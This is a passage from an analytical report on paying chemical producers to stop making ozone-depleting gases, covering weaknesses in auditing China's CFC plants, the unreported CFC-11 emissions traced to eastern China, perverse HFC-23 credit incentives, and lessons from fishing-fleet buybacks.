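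The local environmental bureaus could have corrected some of these errors, but the agency kept them out until 1997, telling them that this made the work simpler. Officials in some bureaus thought the agency wanted to control the Fund's money, according to Zhao and Ortolano. Central officials did not have the staff or the time to check whether completed projects were meeting their goals. Even in 1999, the project office had only a little over 40 employees, half of them temporary.

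The agency brought the bureaus in from February 1997, and the 1998 update of the national plan made them responsible for enforcement, data and project management. This greatly improved the checks, because the bureaus had people near the factories and were already inspecting them for other kinds of pollution. The change could not correct the figures for 1995 and 1996, although auditors could check a plant's old production figures against its CTC purchases if the owner had kept the records.

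### Factories that were not on the list

Quotas and tenders both started from a list of producers, and the money for auditing the listed plants did not cover a search for others. An auditor could visit every listed plant and confirm that each had stayed within its quota while an unlisted factory kept making CFCs.

China had good reason to worry about incomplete lists, since the Fund's programme had already missed more than 1,000 small foam manufacturers. These companies used CFCs, and a chemical plant that made them would be harder to overlook. But the foam companies could have bought from an illegal producer, and the government could not easily ask buyers it didn't know about where they got their CFCs.

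Some local governments did look further. Zhejiang's provincial bureau surveyed the enterprises that produced and used ozone-depleting substances in the province, and Guangdong's public security bureau issued rules on the use of halons. A survey like Zhejiang's might find an unlisted factory. Repeating it after the CFC plants closed would have been particularly useful, because scarcity raises the price of illegal gas and gives newcomers a reason to start making it.

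### Dismantling and certification

Physically closing a plant should make later checks cheaper. The most important equipment in a CFC plant is the reactor and the distillation columns that separate the CFC from the acid and unused raw materials. Storage tanks and filling lines matter less because an owner can easily replace them or use them for other gases. A useful certificate therefore identifies each reactor and column, records how the inspector made sure nobody could use it again, and gives the date. Without that detail, an owner could scrap an old reactor and keep a newer one.

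The demolitions that China ordered in 2007 should have been easy to check. The Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau says the five CFC plants that closed that July were all in one city near Shanghai, so inspectors could have visited them in a single trip.

The World Bank reported in 2014 that inspectors verified and certified the dismantling of old equipment that used these chemicals, such as machinery at foam or refrigerator factories. It did not mention certificates for the plants that made the chemicals. The Bank may have handled plant closures the same way, but its statement does not show that the CFC reactors were destroyed.

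Certification in China had also caused trouble before. Officials held a formal acceptance inspection when a factory completed a project, and some local bureaus first heard of the project when they were invited to the inspection. A foam manufacturer in Tianjin told Zhao that the local bureau had refused to certify its new production line until the company improved its environmental protection. The dispute delayed the start by six months. The manager thought the bureau was punishing the company for not informing it earlier. Involving the bureaus from the beginning would have avoided this and let an inspector see the old equipment in use before being asked to confirm that it was gone.

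Swing plants kept their reactors to make HCFC-22, so auditors had to keep checking them after CFC production ended. If an owner declared 3,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and secretly made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 from unrecorded CTC, the chloroform records would match the declared output. But the plant would need at least 1,720 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, 24 per cent more than the 1,390 tonnes required for the HCFC-22 alone.

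### What happened if a country broke its limit?

The main threat was to withhold the next payment. If India's producers had exceeded the national limit by 1,000 tonnes in 2003 and earned 60 cents a kilogram, they would have gained US$600,000, while the country risked losing its next payment of US$6 million. This was a strong deterrent against small violations but would have been less effective against a very large one, because the penalty stayed the same however much extra gas the plants made.

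A penalty clause can instead deduct a sum for every excess tonne. The deduction has to take account of the chance that auditors will miss the excess:

deduction per kilogram > profit per kilogram ÷ chance of detection

If an owner makes a profit of 60 cents a kilogram by cheating and has a one-in-two chance of being caught, the deduction has to be more than US$1.20 a kilogram to make cheating unprofitable on average. A deduction of US$1 would still leave the owner ahead on average.

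Even this calculation assumes that the cheating owner pays the whole penalty. The agreements were between the Fund and governments, so the government would lose the money first. If India's government had split a US$1 million deduction equally among its four producers, the one that made the extra 1,000 tonnes would have paid US$250,000 and kept US$600,000 in profit. The government therefore had to be willing to fine that company or cancel its quota.

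The Committee was still discussing how to apply penalties when the production agreements had almost ended. UNEP's 2009 report lists the "imposition of penalty clauses" among the subjects for which the Committee had set up small negotiating groups. A year later, the Committee still left the penalty for excess inhaler gas to its own discretion. Recipient countries sat on the Committee, so any deduction was likely to involve bargaining.

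It is unclear whether the Committee ever deducted money from a production agreement. According to the government's figures, China met its early targets, so the Committee would have had no reason to penalize it then. The Committee was patient with projects that were merely late. UNEP reports that four of 35 delayed projects had been completed by the November 2009 meeting, four of 23 by April 2010 and three of 19 by July 2010. The Committee asked for further status reports on some of the delayed projects.

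Withholding money also stops working after the last payment. The Committee dealt with part of this problem in 2010, when it told countries planning to phase out HCFC use to schedule the final tranche after the 2013 consumption figures came in. The Fund could then check the freeze year before making the last payment, but it had no leverage afterwards.

The Fund kept some influence over China because China also wanted money to phase out the next group of chemicals, HCFCs. According to the World Bank, grants for its Chinese HCFC project had reached US$168 million by April 2013, including money for cutting HCFC production by 47,000 tonnes by 2015. A public dispute over hidden CFC production could have put such grants at risk. UNEP (2013) announced that the Fund would verify China's progress before awarding more money for ending HCFC production. The Fund would also subtract any interest China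 earned on the payments, which removed a small reason to ask for money long before it was needed.

A promise to make no further claims was a weaker safeguard, because the extra payment India received for finishing early showed producers that donors might pay more for something the original agreement did not include.

Checking every country every year became too expensive for the Committee once it turned to HCFC users. From 2012, only 20 per cent of the countries with small baselines (up to 360 tonnes) needed verification each year. If these countries were chosen at random, each had about a 49 per cent chance of being verified at least once in three years. With a one-in-five chance of verification each year, a penalty has to be more than five times the gain to discourage cheating that year. The policy made sense for countries that used little, but it would have been a poor way to monitor a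 few large chemical plants, where one missed violation could be very large.

### What evaluators asked for

A 1995 evaluation of the Fund by the consultancy COWI led to a list of 21 actions, which Kelly included in her 2004 study for the World Bank. The parties to the treaty commissioned another evaluation, completed in 2004. The Committee reported on its progress with the recommendations, and was still attaching these reports to its annual accounts in 2008 and 2010.

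After reviewing its earlier production agreements, the Committee decided in 2009 that countries ready to close HCFC plants should request an audit. It kept the plant data forms it had adopted in the mid-1990s. Auditing before negotiating helps with the base-year problem because owners have to defend their output figures before anyone uses them to set a price.

The Fund's evaluation staff was small. According to UNEP, the secretariat's senior monitoring and evaluation officer was due to leave in December 2008, and the Committee agreed to pay for a temporary replacement in 2009 while it decided what the evaluation programme should do next. India had ended ordinary CFC production only a few months earlier.

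In the same year, the secretariat tried to predict which countries would miss their targets. Members of the Committee were worried about how many countries it had listed as at risk. All 83 governments that responded were confident they would comply. The secretariat proposed changes to its risk indicators after 31 governments had commented. Governments could correct mistakes in the secretariat's data, but their confidence was weak evidence about factories they had not inspected.

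## Did the closures last?

The World Bank completed its review of the Chinese project in December 2013 and rated the risk to the results as negligible. An independent review in February 2015 put the risk at "negligible to low" and rated the quality of the project's monitoring as substantial. By then CFC-11 emissions had been elevated for about two years, and scientists later concluded that someone was making the gas again.

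The project's indicator for CFC production was zero, but it included only output the authorities knew about. Scientists found the newly produced CFCs by sampling air at remote sites around the world.

### What the air samples showed

CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, long enough to spread around the planet, so a dozen remote sites can track the global total. After production ends, gas keeps leaking from the "bank", the CFC-11 held in old insulating foam and cooling equipment. The bank held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. As it empties, less leaks out each year, and the concentration in the air should fall faster.

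Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, although earlier projections showed the decline speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017, the concentration fell by only about 1.0 ppt a year.

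Emissions follow from a simple budget:

emissions = amount destroyed during the year + change in the amount in the air

CFC-11 emissions must have averaged about 53,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012. The atmosphere held an average of about 6.0 million tonnes over that period (247 ppt, at about 24,300 tonnes per ppt). CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down in the stratosphere each year, but the amount in the air fell by only 51,000 tonnes a year.

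Montzka and colleagues used a model that divides the atmosphere into several boxes. They estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for the same period and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The level of emissions is less certain than the increase. If the true lifetime were 52 years, emissions would have been about 11,000 tonnes a year higher in both periods, so the increase would hardly change.

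A bigger problem is that the exchange of air between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere varies from year to year with the weather, so a few unusual years could slow the fall in CFC-11 at ground level without any new emissions. When the scientists ran three-dimensional models with real weather data, they found that the increase in emissions might be up to 50 per cent smaller than they had first calculated. Weather could not explain the whole slowdown, because the simulated concentrations fell faster than the real ones when emissions were held constant.

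Two other observations supported this conclusion. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, so the air there contains slightly more of it than the air in the Southern Hemisphere. After 2012 this difference grew by 50 per cent, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where polluted air arrives from eastern Asia each autumn, levels of HCFC-22 and methylene chloride had risen and fallen together since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them.

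Montzka and colleagues also considered whether demolishing insulated buildings might be making old foam leak faster. They thought it unlikely, because the leaks should have appeared first in the industrialised countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. If reported production was accurate, the share of the bank that escapes each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

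### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to locate a source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. They fed weather data into computer models that simulate how such plumes travel, as some of the scientists explained in Dialogue Earth.

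Suppose the model calculates that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from one province would add 0.5 ppt to the reading at Gosan whenever the wind blows from there. If readings on those days are 4 ppt above the clean-air level, the province is emitting about 8,000 tonnes a year. The real calculation estimates emissions from many areas at once, which makes it harder to separate one province's emissions from its neighbour's.

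Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The study found no significant increase in any other region with adequate monitoring, but much of the world lacked it, so the source of the rest is unknown.

The measurements could show where the gas entered the air, but according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the study could not identify the industry responsible.

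### What foam makers told investigators

The evidence about the industry came from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit group that investigates environmental crime. In 2018 it contacted Chinese companies that make rigid polyurethane foam, which builders use as insulation. Manufacturers use a gas called a "blowing agent" to form the bubbles in the foam. According to EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 as their blowing agent, and their executives described this as common practice.

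Green Building Advisor (2018) reports that 21 companies responded. Eighteen out of 21 is a high proportion, but the companies that agreed to discuss their blowing agents may not have been typical. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) quotes one seller's estimate that CFC-11 made up 70 per cent of the blowing agent in use, but a seller of CFC-11 is likely to meet mostly people who want it.

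The interviews are better evidence that the practice existed than of its scale. Laboratory tests also support its existence. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg*, a follow-up from later in 2018, reported that independent laboratories had found CFC-11 in foam samples supplied by some of the same companies.

The companies told EIA that they preferred CFC-11 for its quality and price. Some made their own, and others bought it from factories they would not identify.

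### How much gas did it take?

The parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of technical experts, to find possible sources. TEAP (2019) concluded that the new CFC-11 had probably gone into closed-cell foam, the rigid kind the EIA had investigated. It considered refrigeration, aerosols and flexible foam unlikely uses, mostly because cheaper substitutes existed or the equipment that used CFC-11 had nearly disappeared.

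Closed-cell foam traps most of its gas, so emissions are lower than production. Industry estimates put losses at 4 to 10 per cent while a plant makes the gas and 17 to 50 per cent while a manufacturer blows the foam. Between 20 and 55 of every 100 tonnes therefore escape during these two stages. Extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year would require production of between 24,000 and 64,000 tonnes a year. If the weather accounts for half of the extra emissions, the range is 12,000 to 32,000 tonnes.

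TEAP's most likely scenario was 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2012 onwards. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated an average of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Their upper figure is higher partly because they compared emissions with what the shrinking bank should have been releasing by then, rather than with the level before 2013.

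These are very large quantities for an illegal industry. TEAP's estimate is about as much as all of China's CFC plants made in 1997, and three to six times the CFC-11 that the country's foam makers used in 2001. The lower estimates look more plausible, although the insulation market may have grown enough to absorb the amount TEAP estimated, the 2001 figure may have missed many small foam makers that never dealt with the Fund, and some of the gas may have gone to other countries. Montzka and colleagues had similar doubts about the very highest totals, because the CFC-11 production that developing countries reported had peaked below 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s.

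### What kind of plant made it?

TEAP examined 22 ways of making CFC-11 and considered two the most likely. One uses a very small plant with minimal equipment to turn CTC into low-grade CFC-11, good enough for foam. The other switches some capacity to CFCs at a large plant that normally makes HCFC-22 or HFC-32, a newer refrigerant.

If the world needed 50,000 tonnes a year or more, TEAP thought it less likely that small plants alone had supplied it, since that would have taken, for example, a hundred plants making 500 tonnes each. Large HCFC-22 plants had the capacity, but after several governments sent in more information, TEAP decided that inspectors were watching these plants too closely for them to be a likely source. It kept this route on its list only because it was technically feasible.

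HFC-32 plants could help explain the gap. Making 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would take at least 20,000 tonnes of spare HFC-32 capacity, and TEAP estimated that about 50,000 tonnes of spare capacity was available from 2012 to 2016. HFC-32 does not damage the ozone layer, so auditors checking on CFCs and HCFCs presumably had less reason to visit these plants. However, TEAP offered no evidence that any particular HFC-32 plant had made CFCs.

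### Did a paid plant start up again?

TEAP rated production in an existing dedicated CFC plant as "less likely but possible". China had ordered firms to demolish their CFC equipment in 2007. The people the EIA interviewed said the gas came from unlicensed factories.

The location of the emissions is some evidence of whether the closed plants restarted. The five plants that closed in July 2007 were reportedly all in one city near Shanghai, well south of the emissions in Shandong and Hebei. But foam factories release a large share of the gas, so the emissions could come from where CFC-11 was used rather than where it was made. China had also closed 31 other CFC and halon factories before then, and some of those may have been further north.

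None of these investigations identified a plant that took the Fund's money and later made CFC-11, but none ruled one out. New, unlisted plants are the best explanation for at least part of the output, because some foam makers admitted to making their own gas. A former producer could also have been involved without reopening a closed plant, because the Fund paid owners only to give up particular plants, and an owner or engineer who had left the industry still knew how to build another.

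### Why it was easy to start again

The chemistry for making CFC-11 is old and simple, and foam can be made with less pure gas than most other uses required. TEAP thought a small plant designed for the purpose could make almost pure CFC-11 in batches, with little or no unwanted CFC-12 to sell or hide.

The raw material, CTC, was plentiful too. TEAP estimated that plants that produce CTC as a by-product could have supplied up to 305,000 tonnes worldwide in 2016 after meeting existing local commitments. Illegal production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would have needed 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of CTC, depending on how much CFC-12 was produced alongside it. Only China had enough spare capacity at such plants to supply large-scale CFC-11 production. A chemical company also has a reason to sell CTC without checking how it will be used if it would otherwise have to store or destroy it.

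Demand for CFC-11 came back partly because of the HCFC phase-out. Many foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with HCFC-141b, a weaker ozone-depleting substance. Limits on HCFCs in developing countries began in 2013, and HCFC-141b became scarcer and more expensive just as CFC-11 emissions started to rise. Foam makers could switch back with only small changes to their recipes. TEAP also suggested that some companies wrongly believed CFC-11 would make their foam less flammable and save them the cost of fire retardants.

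Some users may not have known what they were buying. Many small manufacturers buy a liquid with the blowing agent already mixed in, and a supplier could falsely label it. TEAP argued in its preliminary report that large suppliers would be unlikely to risk their reputations by doing this. It deleted the remark from the final version, citing Volkswagen and Enron as companies that had knowingly broken the law.

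TEAP saw an offer of CFC-11 at US$2,200 a tonne, a price at which selling 50,000 tonnes a year would bring in US$110 million annually. The Fund had agreed to pay US$150 million over about ten years to end roughly 50,000 tonnes of yearly output in China. That payment compensated existing owners for lost profits but gave nothing to newcomers attracted by a market without lawful competitors.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

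Chinese inspectors searched for illegal CFC-11 in late 2018 and 2019. They found and closed some production sites, but the production they found was small compared with what atmospheric measurements implied. The government also announced tougher enforcement. According to EIA, the Chinese plastics industry's association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents.

CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell sharply. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues estimated that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. A second measurement network, with its own stations and instruments, also found that concentrations were falling faster. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 was no longer correlated with other pollutants in autumn 2019, although air was still arriving from eastern Asia and the other pollutants were still correlated with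 each other.

A team led by Sunyoung Park, a geochemist at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, used data from Gosan and Hateruma to estimate later emissions. According to Science News, the team found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average for 2014–2017. The region's emissions of related chemicals also fell. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, so other regions probably cut theirs as well.

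Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was the most likely cause of the fall in emissions. The timing fits reasonably well, and the pandemic can't have been the cause because emissions had fallen before the end of 2019. But the gap between the hemispheres began to narrow around the middle of 2018, before the main inspections, though changes in the weather make that date uncertain. If the date is right, the publicity after the scientists published in May 2018 and the EIA in July may have frightened some producers into stopping before inspectors reached them.

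That would also explain how emissions fell so far when inspectors had found so little. It would mean that many of the producers never had to identify themselves, and that some still have their equipment.

Foam made with the unreported CFC-11 is still in buildings. Montzka and colleagues calculate that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the global bank of CFC-11, or 6 to 45 per cent. This gas will leak out over decades. If the fall in emissions lasts, they expect the leaking gas to add less than 2.5 per cent to the atmospheric chlorine from other gases.

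### Did the agreements fail?

One way to judge the agreement with China is by how much production it prevented beyond the treaty's limits. If China's quotas had fallen in a straight line from 1997 output to zero in 2010, they would have kept production a total of about 81,000 tonnes below those limits. Unreported production from 2013 to 2018, at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, totalled between 150,000 and 600,000 tonnes. Not all of it was necessarily Chinese, but even if China produced only half of the lowest estimate, that would cancel most of the 81,000-tonne reduction.

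This comparison is unfair to the agreement in one respect, because the agreement did not cause the illegal production. HCFC-141b would have become scarce in 2013 even if the Fund had paid no one in 1999. Without the payments, China might have let its registered plants keep running past the treaty's deadlines, and they would then have produced far more CFCs than were used in a few years of illegal foam production.

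Defenders can also say that the agreement worked at the plants it covered, and that the problem was weak enforcement. The EIA also saw enforcement as the problem. In BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*, its spokesperson called enforcement "not a luxury but necessary" to the treaty's success. The quick fall in emissions after 2018 supports this view, since an industry that shrinks within a year or so of exposure had probably survived because enforcement was weak.

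One weakness in this defence is that China had promised to end production across the whole country. If the agreement covered only the listed plants, it lost its main advantage over paying factories one by one. The Fund also paid for policing, including quotas, audits and a government office to run them, but most of the pressure to keep monitoring ended with the instalments, as it had in Russia.

The evidence suggests that policing was the main failure. The payments probably did close the plants they were meant to close, and no comparable production of CFC-12, an equally important product, has appeared. The World Bank wrongly treated the absence of registered producers as evidence that production would not return. Its reviewers could have asked what CFC-11 would sell for, how much spare CTC was available and who would notice a new plant. The answers would not have justified rating the risk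 as negligible.

### Watching the air since 2018

The Environmental Investigation Agency warned in 2018 that illegal producers could reappear elsewhere. Atmospheric monitoring stations like Gosan and Hateruma are the best independent check for illegal production because factory owners cannot falsify their readings, but they detect emissions only from regions upwind.

Progress on filling the gaps in monitoring has been slow. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) lists regional monitoring among the main agenda items at the November meeting in Nairobi. Delegates were due to hear about possible sites for monitoring stations and the likely cost of building them. The European Union was funding a pilot project to measure regional emissions. The agenda also included feedstock and emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product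 of making HCFC-22.

The parties adopted another decision on regional monitoring at that meeting. By July 2026, officials had made progress in identifying sites and had begun informal talks with the governments concerned, according to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The Multilateral Fund was preparing pilot monitoring projects, and the Ozone Secretariat was developing a tool to estimate costs in each country. Most of this work was still preparatory eight years after Montzka and colleagues published their first results.

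The Fund's involvement is a change from its earlier production agreements, which paid for checks at factories. Experts estimated that the Fund would need between US$1.2 billion and US$1.7 billion for 2027–2029, including money for pilot monitoring projects.

The treaty's institutions are under strain, however. The Ozone Secretariat warned in July 2026 that its reserves would drop below the required level by 2031 if governments paid only 75 per cent of their contributions and it kept spending at the current rate. The parties had also failed to agree in Nairobi on who should fill the Eastern European seat on the Implementation Committee, which deals with countries that break the rules. They scheduled an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok to settle it. The Secretariat's head said a vote there would be the first time in the treaty's 40 years that governments had failed to reach consensus.

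Small producers would be hard to detect even with more stations. At the loss rates above, a new plant making 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year for closed-cell foam would release between 1,000 and 2,750 tonnes straight away. That is less than the 3,000-tonne uncertainty in the estimate of eastern China's increase, and that region already had two stations downwind. Inspectors would probably have a better chance of finding the plant by tracing its CTC.

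## When has paying producers to stop worked or backfired in other industries?

Payments have backfired when owners could earn more by producing more of what the payer wanted to end, or by waiting for the next payment. Payments have worked best where there were few producers, newcomers could not replace them, and customers had another source of supply. One of the worst failures was in the chemical industry that the Multilateral Fund was paying to shrink.

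### Credits that rewarded making waste

Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a campaign group's briefing, puts its warming effect at 11,700 times that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 climate treaty known as the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries and count them towards their targets. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn thousands of credits by burning one tonne of HFC-23.

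Buyers paid about US$140,000 for the destruction of a tonne of HFC-23, 70 times the cost of burning it, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a 2006 New York Times report on a plant in the Chinese city of Quzhou, where a US$5 million incinerator was expected to earn about US$500 million in credits.

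A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and produces 2 per cent of that amount in waste HFC-23. It burns the 200 tonnes of waste, earning US$28 million in credits and spending US$400,000 on incineration. If it runs the reactor so that the waste rises to 3 per cent, it earns another US$14 million. The extra 100 tonnes would not have existed without the credits, so burning them does nothing for the climate. But the buyers of the extra 1.17 million credits are allowed to emit another 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

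Operators seem to have done something like this. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Schneider compared the same plants at different times, so differences in their age or design cannot easily explain the result. Raphael Calel, in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, called the evidence compelling.

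The credits could also increase production of HCFC-22. Carbon Market Watch estimated that profits from the credits were as much as five times the profit from selling the HCFC-22, so a plant could gain by making gas it had trouble selling. The rules limited how much of a plant's output could earn credits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), several plants made exactly the eligible amount each year, after making lower or more variable amounts before the credits began.

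Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the CDM's governing board suspended the crediting method in 2010, after an official panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes. The World Bank had defended the method, and had invested in HFC-23 credits while overseeing the Chinese and Indian production agreements.

The harm to the climate may have been smaller than these figures suggest. The projects destroyed gas that many plants would otherwise have released, and the rules gave no credit for some real reductions, which could have offset much of the false credit. But the scheme still paid about US$12 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent when destroying the gas cost about 17 cents per tonne, and it encouraged plants to make more of an ozone-depleting gas.

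The Fund later had to deal with HCFC-22. The treaty set developing countries' HCFC baselines at the average of 2009 and 2010, when many of these plants were earning credits. Any extra HCFC-22 they made in those years raised the baseline from which their governments later had to cut.

The production agreements avoided the worst of this because their total payment was fixed, so a Chinese CFC plant could not earn more from the Fund by making more gas. The Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), now requires countries to limit waste emissions of HFC-23 by destroying the gas, and the Fund may pay the cost. Compliance is uneven. China reported releasing 937.8 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Argentina, India and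 Mexico reported releasing none, which the agency found surprising because even the best equipment lets some gas escape.

### The 2013 agreement to end HCFC production in China

In April 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China, which made 92 per cent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, to close its HCFC industry by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* puts the maximum at US$385 million, and UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives US$380 million.

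Several of its terms deal with weaknesses in the earlier agreements. China had to retire idle capacity as well as the plants in use. Donors had struggled to price idle capacity in Russia, and Chinese owners could easily have used theirs to make gas above the quota.

Plants that accepted payment to close could not switch to making HCFCs for feedstock, a use the treaty does not limit. Without this condition, an owner could have been paid to close a line, kept the same reactor running to supply a plastics manufacturer, and lost very little.

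China also agreed to close and dismantle lines "producing only HCFCs for uses controlled under the Montreal Protocol", as quoted by UN News. Lines that already supplied both refrigerant and feedstock customers apparently did not have to close, so the swing-plant problem remained on a smaller scale.

The Fund divided the money into stages and required verification before each new award. The first stage paid US$95 million over four years for a freeze in 2013 and a 10 per cent cut by 2015. China received a quarter of the money for a tenth of the reduction, a large early share like India's in 1999. But most of the money remained unpaid, which gave the Fund leverage for much longer than the last instalments of the CFC agreements had.

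If the first stage paid for the 47,000 tonnes of yearly output that the World Bank expected China to cut by 2015, the price was about US$2.02 a kilogram, compared with US$2.98 for CFCs. But HCFCs destroy far less ozone. The Chinese government estimated that closing the industry would avoid 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs, equal to 300,000 ODP tonnes, or about 0.07 kilograms of ODP per kilogram. At that ratio, the Fund paid about US$29 for each kilogram of yearly ODP, nearly ten times as much as for CFCs.

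The climate figures look much better. The government expected the closures to avoid emissions equal to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at about 5 US cents a tonne. That figure is probably far too low, because the estimate appears to assume that production would otherwise have continued, although the treaty already required China to stop. Even if the agreement caused only a twentieth of the reduction, the cost is about US$1 a tonne, a small fraction of what buyers had paid for HFC-23 credits.

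The 2013 terms did not require a search for factories outside the agreement. Unreported CFC-11 production in eastern China began at about the same time.

### Where the HCFC agreement stands

China has reached the second stage of the plan. UNEP reports that in December 2024 the Executive Committee noted the verification report for 2023, reviewed progress under the stage's second tranche and approved a tranche. The World Bank also submitted to the Committee a Chinese investigation of how companies use HCFCs as feedstock, which suggests that the funders are still worried about the feedstock exemption.

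The Committee then discussed HFC-23 at two meetings. In May 2025 it asked its secretariat to summarise recent scientific studies and invited China to study the economics of turning this waste gas into other chemicals. Payment for closing HCFC plants is therefore still tied to HFC-23, a by-product that the carbon market had made very profitable.

By 2025 developing countries had to be 67.5 per cent below their HCFC baselines, and their reported consumption was ahead of schedule. But the Environmental Investigation Agency points out that their reported production had exceeded their consumption every year since 2014. By 2024 the surplus had reached 19,976 ODP tonnes, enough for 1.7 years of use at the 2025 limit. Some of it may be legitimate stock for repairing old air conditioners after 2030, and some may reflect errors in the data. It could also supply a black market. Producers in Russia also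 built up stocks when the country announced a closing date for its CFC plants.

### What the Fund may pay HFC producers

The next plant owners to be paid will be those that make HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Committee began discussing how to fund cuts in HFCs in 2017 and agreed on most of the cost guidelines in December 2024. It reported them to the parties for their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi.

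The guidelines allow payments to producers for lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the dismantling of plants. They also cover patents, research and conversion to gases that cause less warming, where feasible and cost-effective. Listing workers separately is an improvement on China's CFC tenders, where severance pay made a bid less competitive.

The guidelines give no method for calculating lost profit. Once countries have officially reported their HFC production, a sub-group of the Committee will consider payment case by case for cuts that the treaty itself requires. It is still unsettled whether an owner who cuts only as fast as the law requires has lost anything, which is the question that made India's price so hard to judge.

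The cut-off dates are again generous. Capacity is eligible if it was built before 1 January 2020 in countries with baseline years of 2020 to 2022, or before 1 January 2024 in countries with baseline years of 2024 to 2026. India is in the later group, so an Indian factory could qualify even if its owner built it seven years after governments agreed to limit HFCs.

Mexico's HFC imports jumped suspiciously in 2022, one of the years used to set its baseline, largely because of two new importers. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a later analysis found that the jump came from excess imports and stockpiling instead of real demand. The agency wants the Fund to exclude such quantities when it decides what to pay for. The extra imports raised the baseline, though nobody has shown that the importers intended this.

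Firms that use these gases may also be paid more than once. A manufacturer that stopped using CFCs or HCFCs with the Fund's help can apply again for help to stop using HFCs. This is reasonable when the Fund recommended the switch to HFCs, as it often did. But owners also learn that they may be paid again after being paid to stop using one chemical.

### Fishing boats and the next buyout

Governments have learned about repeat payments mostly from fishing. When a fleet grows too large for its fish stocks, a government may buy boats or licences from owners who agree to leave. In theory, the smaller fleet catches less, the stock recovers and those who remain earn more.

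The higher earnings then attract new investment. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, explains that the long-run gains depend on whether authorities can stop owners from replacing or expanding their fishing capital. Suppose 100 boats catch 100 tonnes each, and the government buys 20 of them. The catch falls from 10,000 tonnes to 8,000. If the owners of the other 80 boats then fit better gear and stay out longer, so that each boat lands 125 tonnes, the catch returns to 10,000 tonnes and the government has paid for 20 boats without saving any fish.

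Critics of buybacks had long noted that capacity tends to return in this way. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, also considered what owners do when they expect a buyback. Suppose a new boat costs US$1 million and will earn US$900,000 from fishing over its life, in today's money. Nobody would build it. But if the owner sees an even chance that the government will later buy the boat for US$300,000 more than its remaining earnings are worth, the expected gain of US$150,000 raises the boat's value to US$1.05 million. The owner then builds it, and the fleet grows before the government has spent anything.

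Owners can also keep licences they no longer use, because an idle licence might be worth something in the next buyback round. The prospect of public money can also discourage owners from funding a buyback themselves. In Norway, boat owners dropped a plan to do so after learning that the government was prepared to help.

Economists call this a time consistency problem. A government wants owners to believe that today's buyout is the last, but owners know that another will look sensible once the fleet has grown again. A promise never to pay again is credible only to the extent that the government is willing to let the industry struggle.

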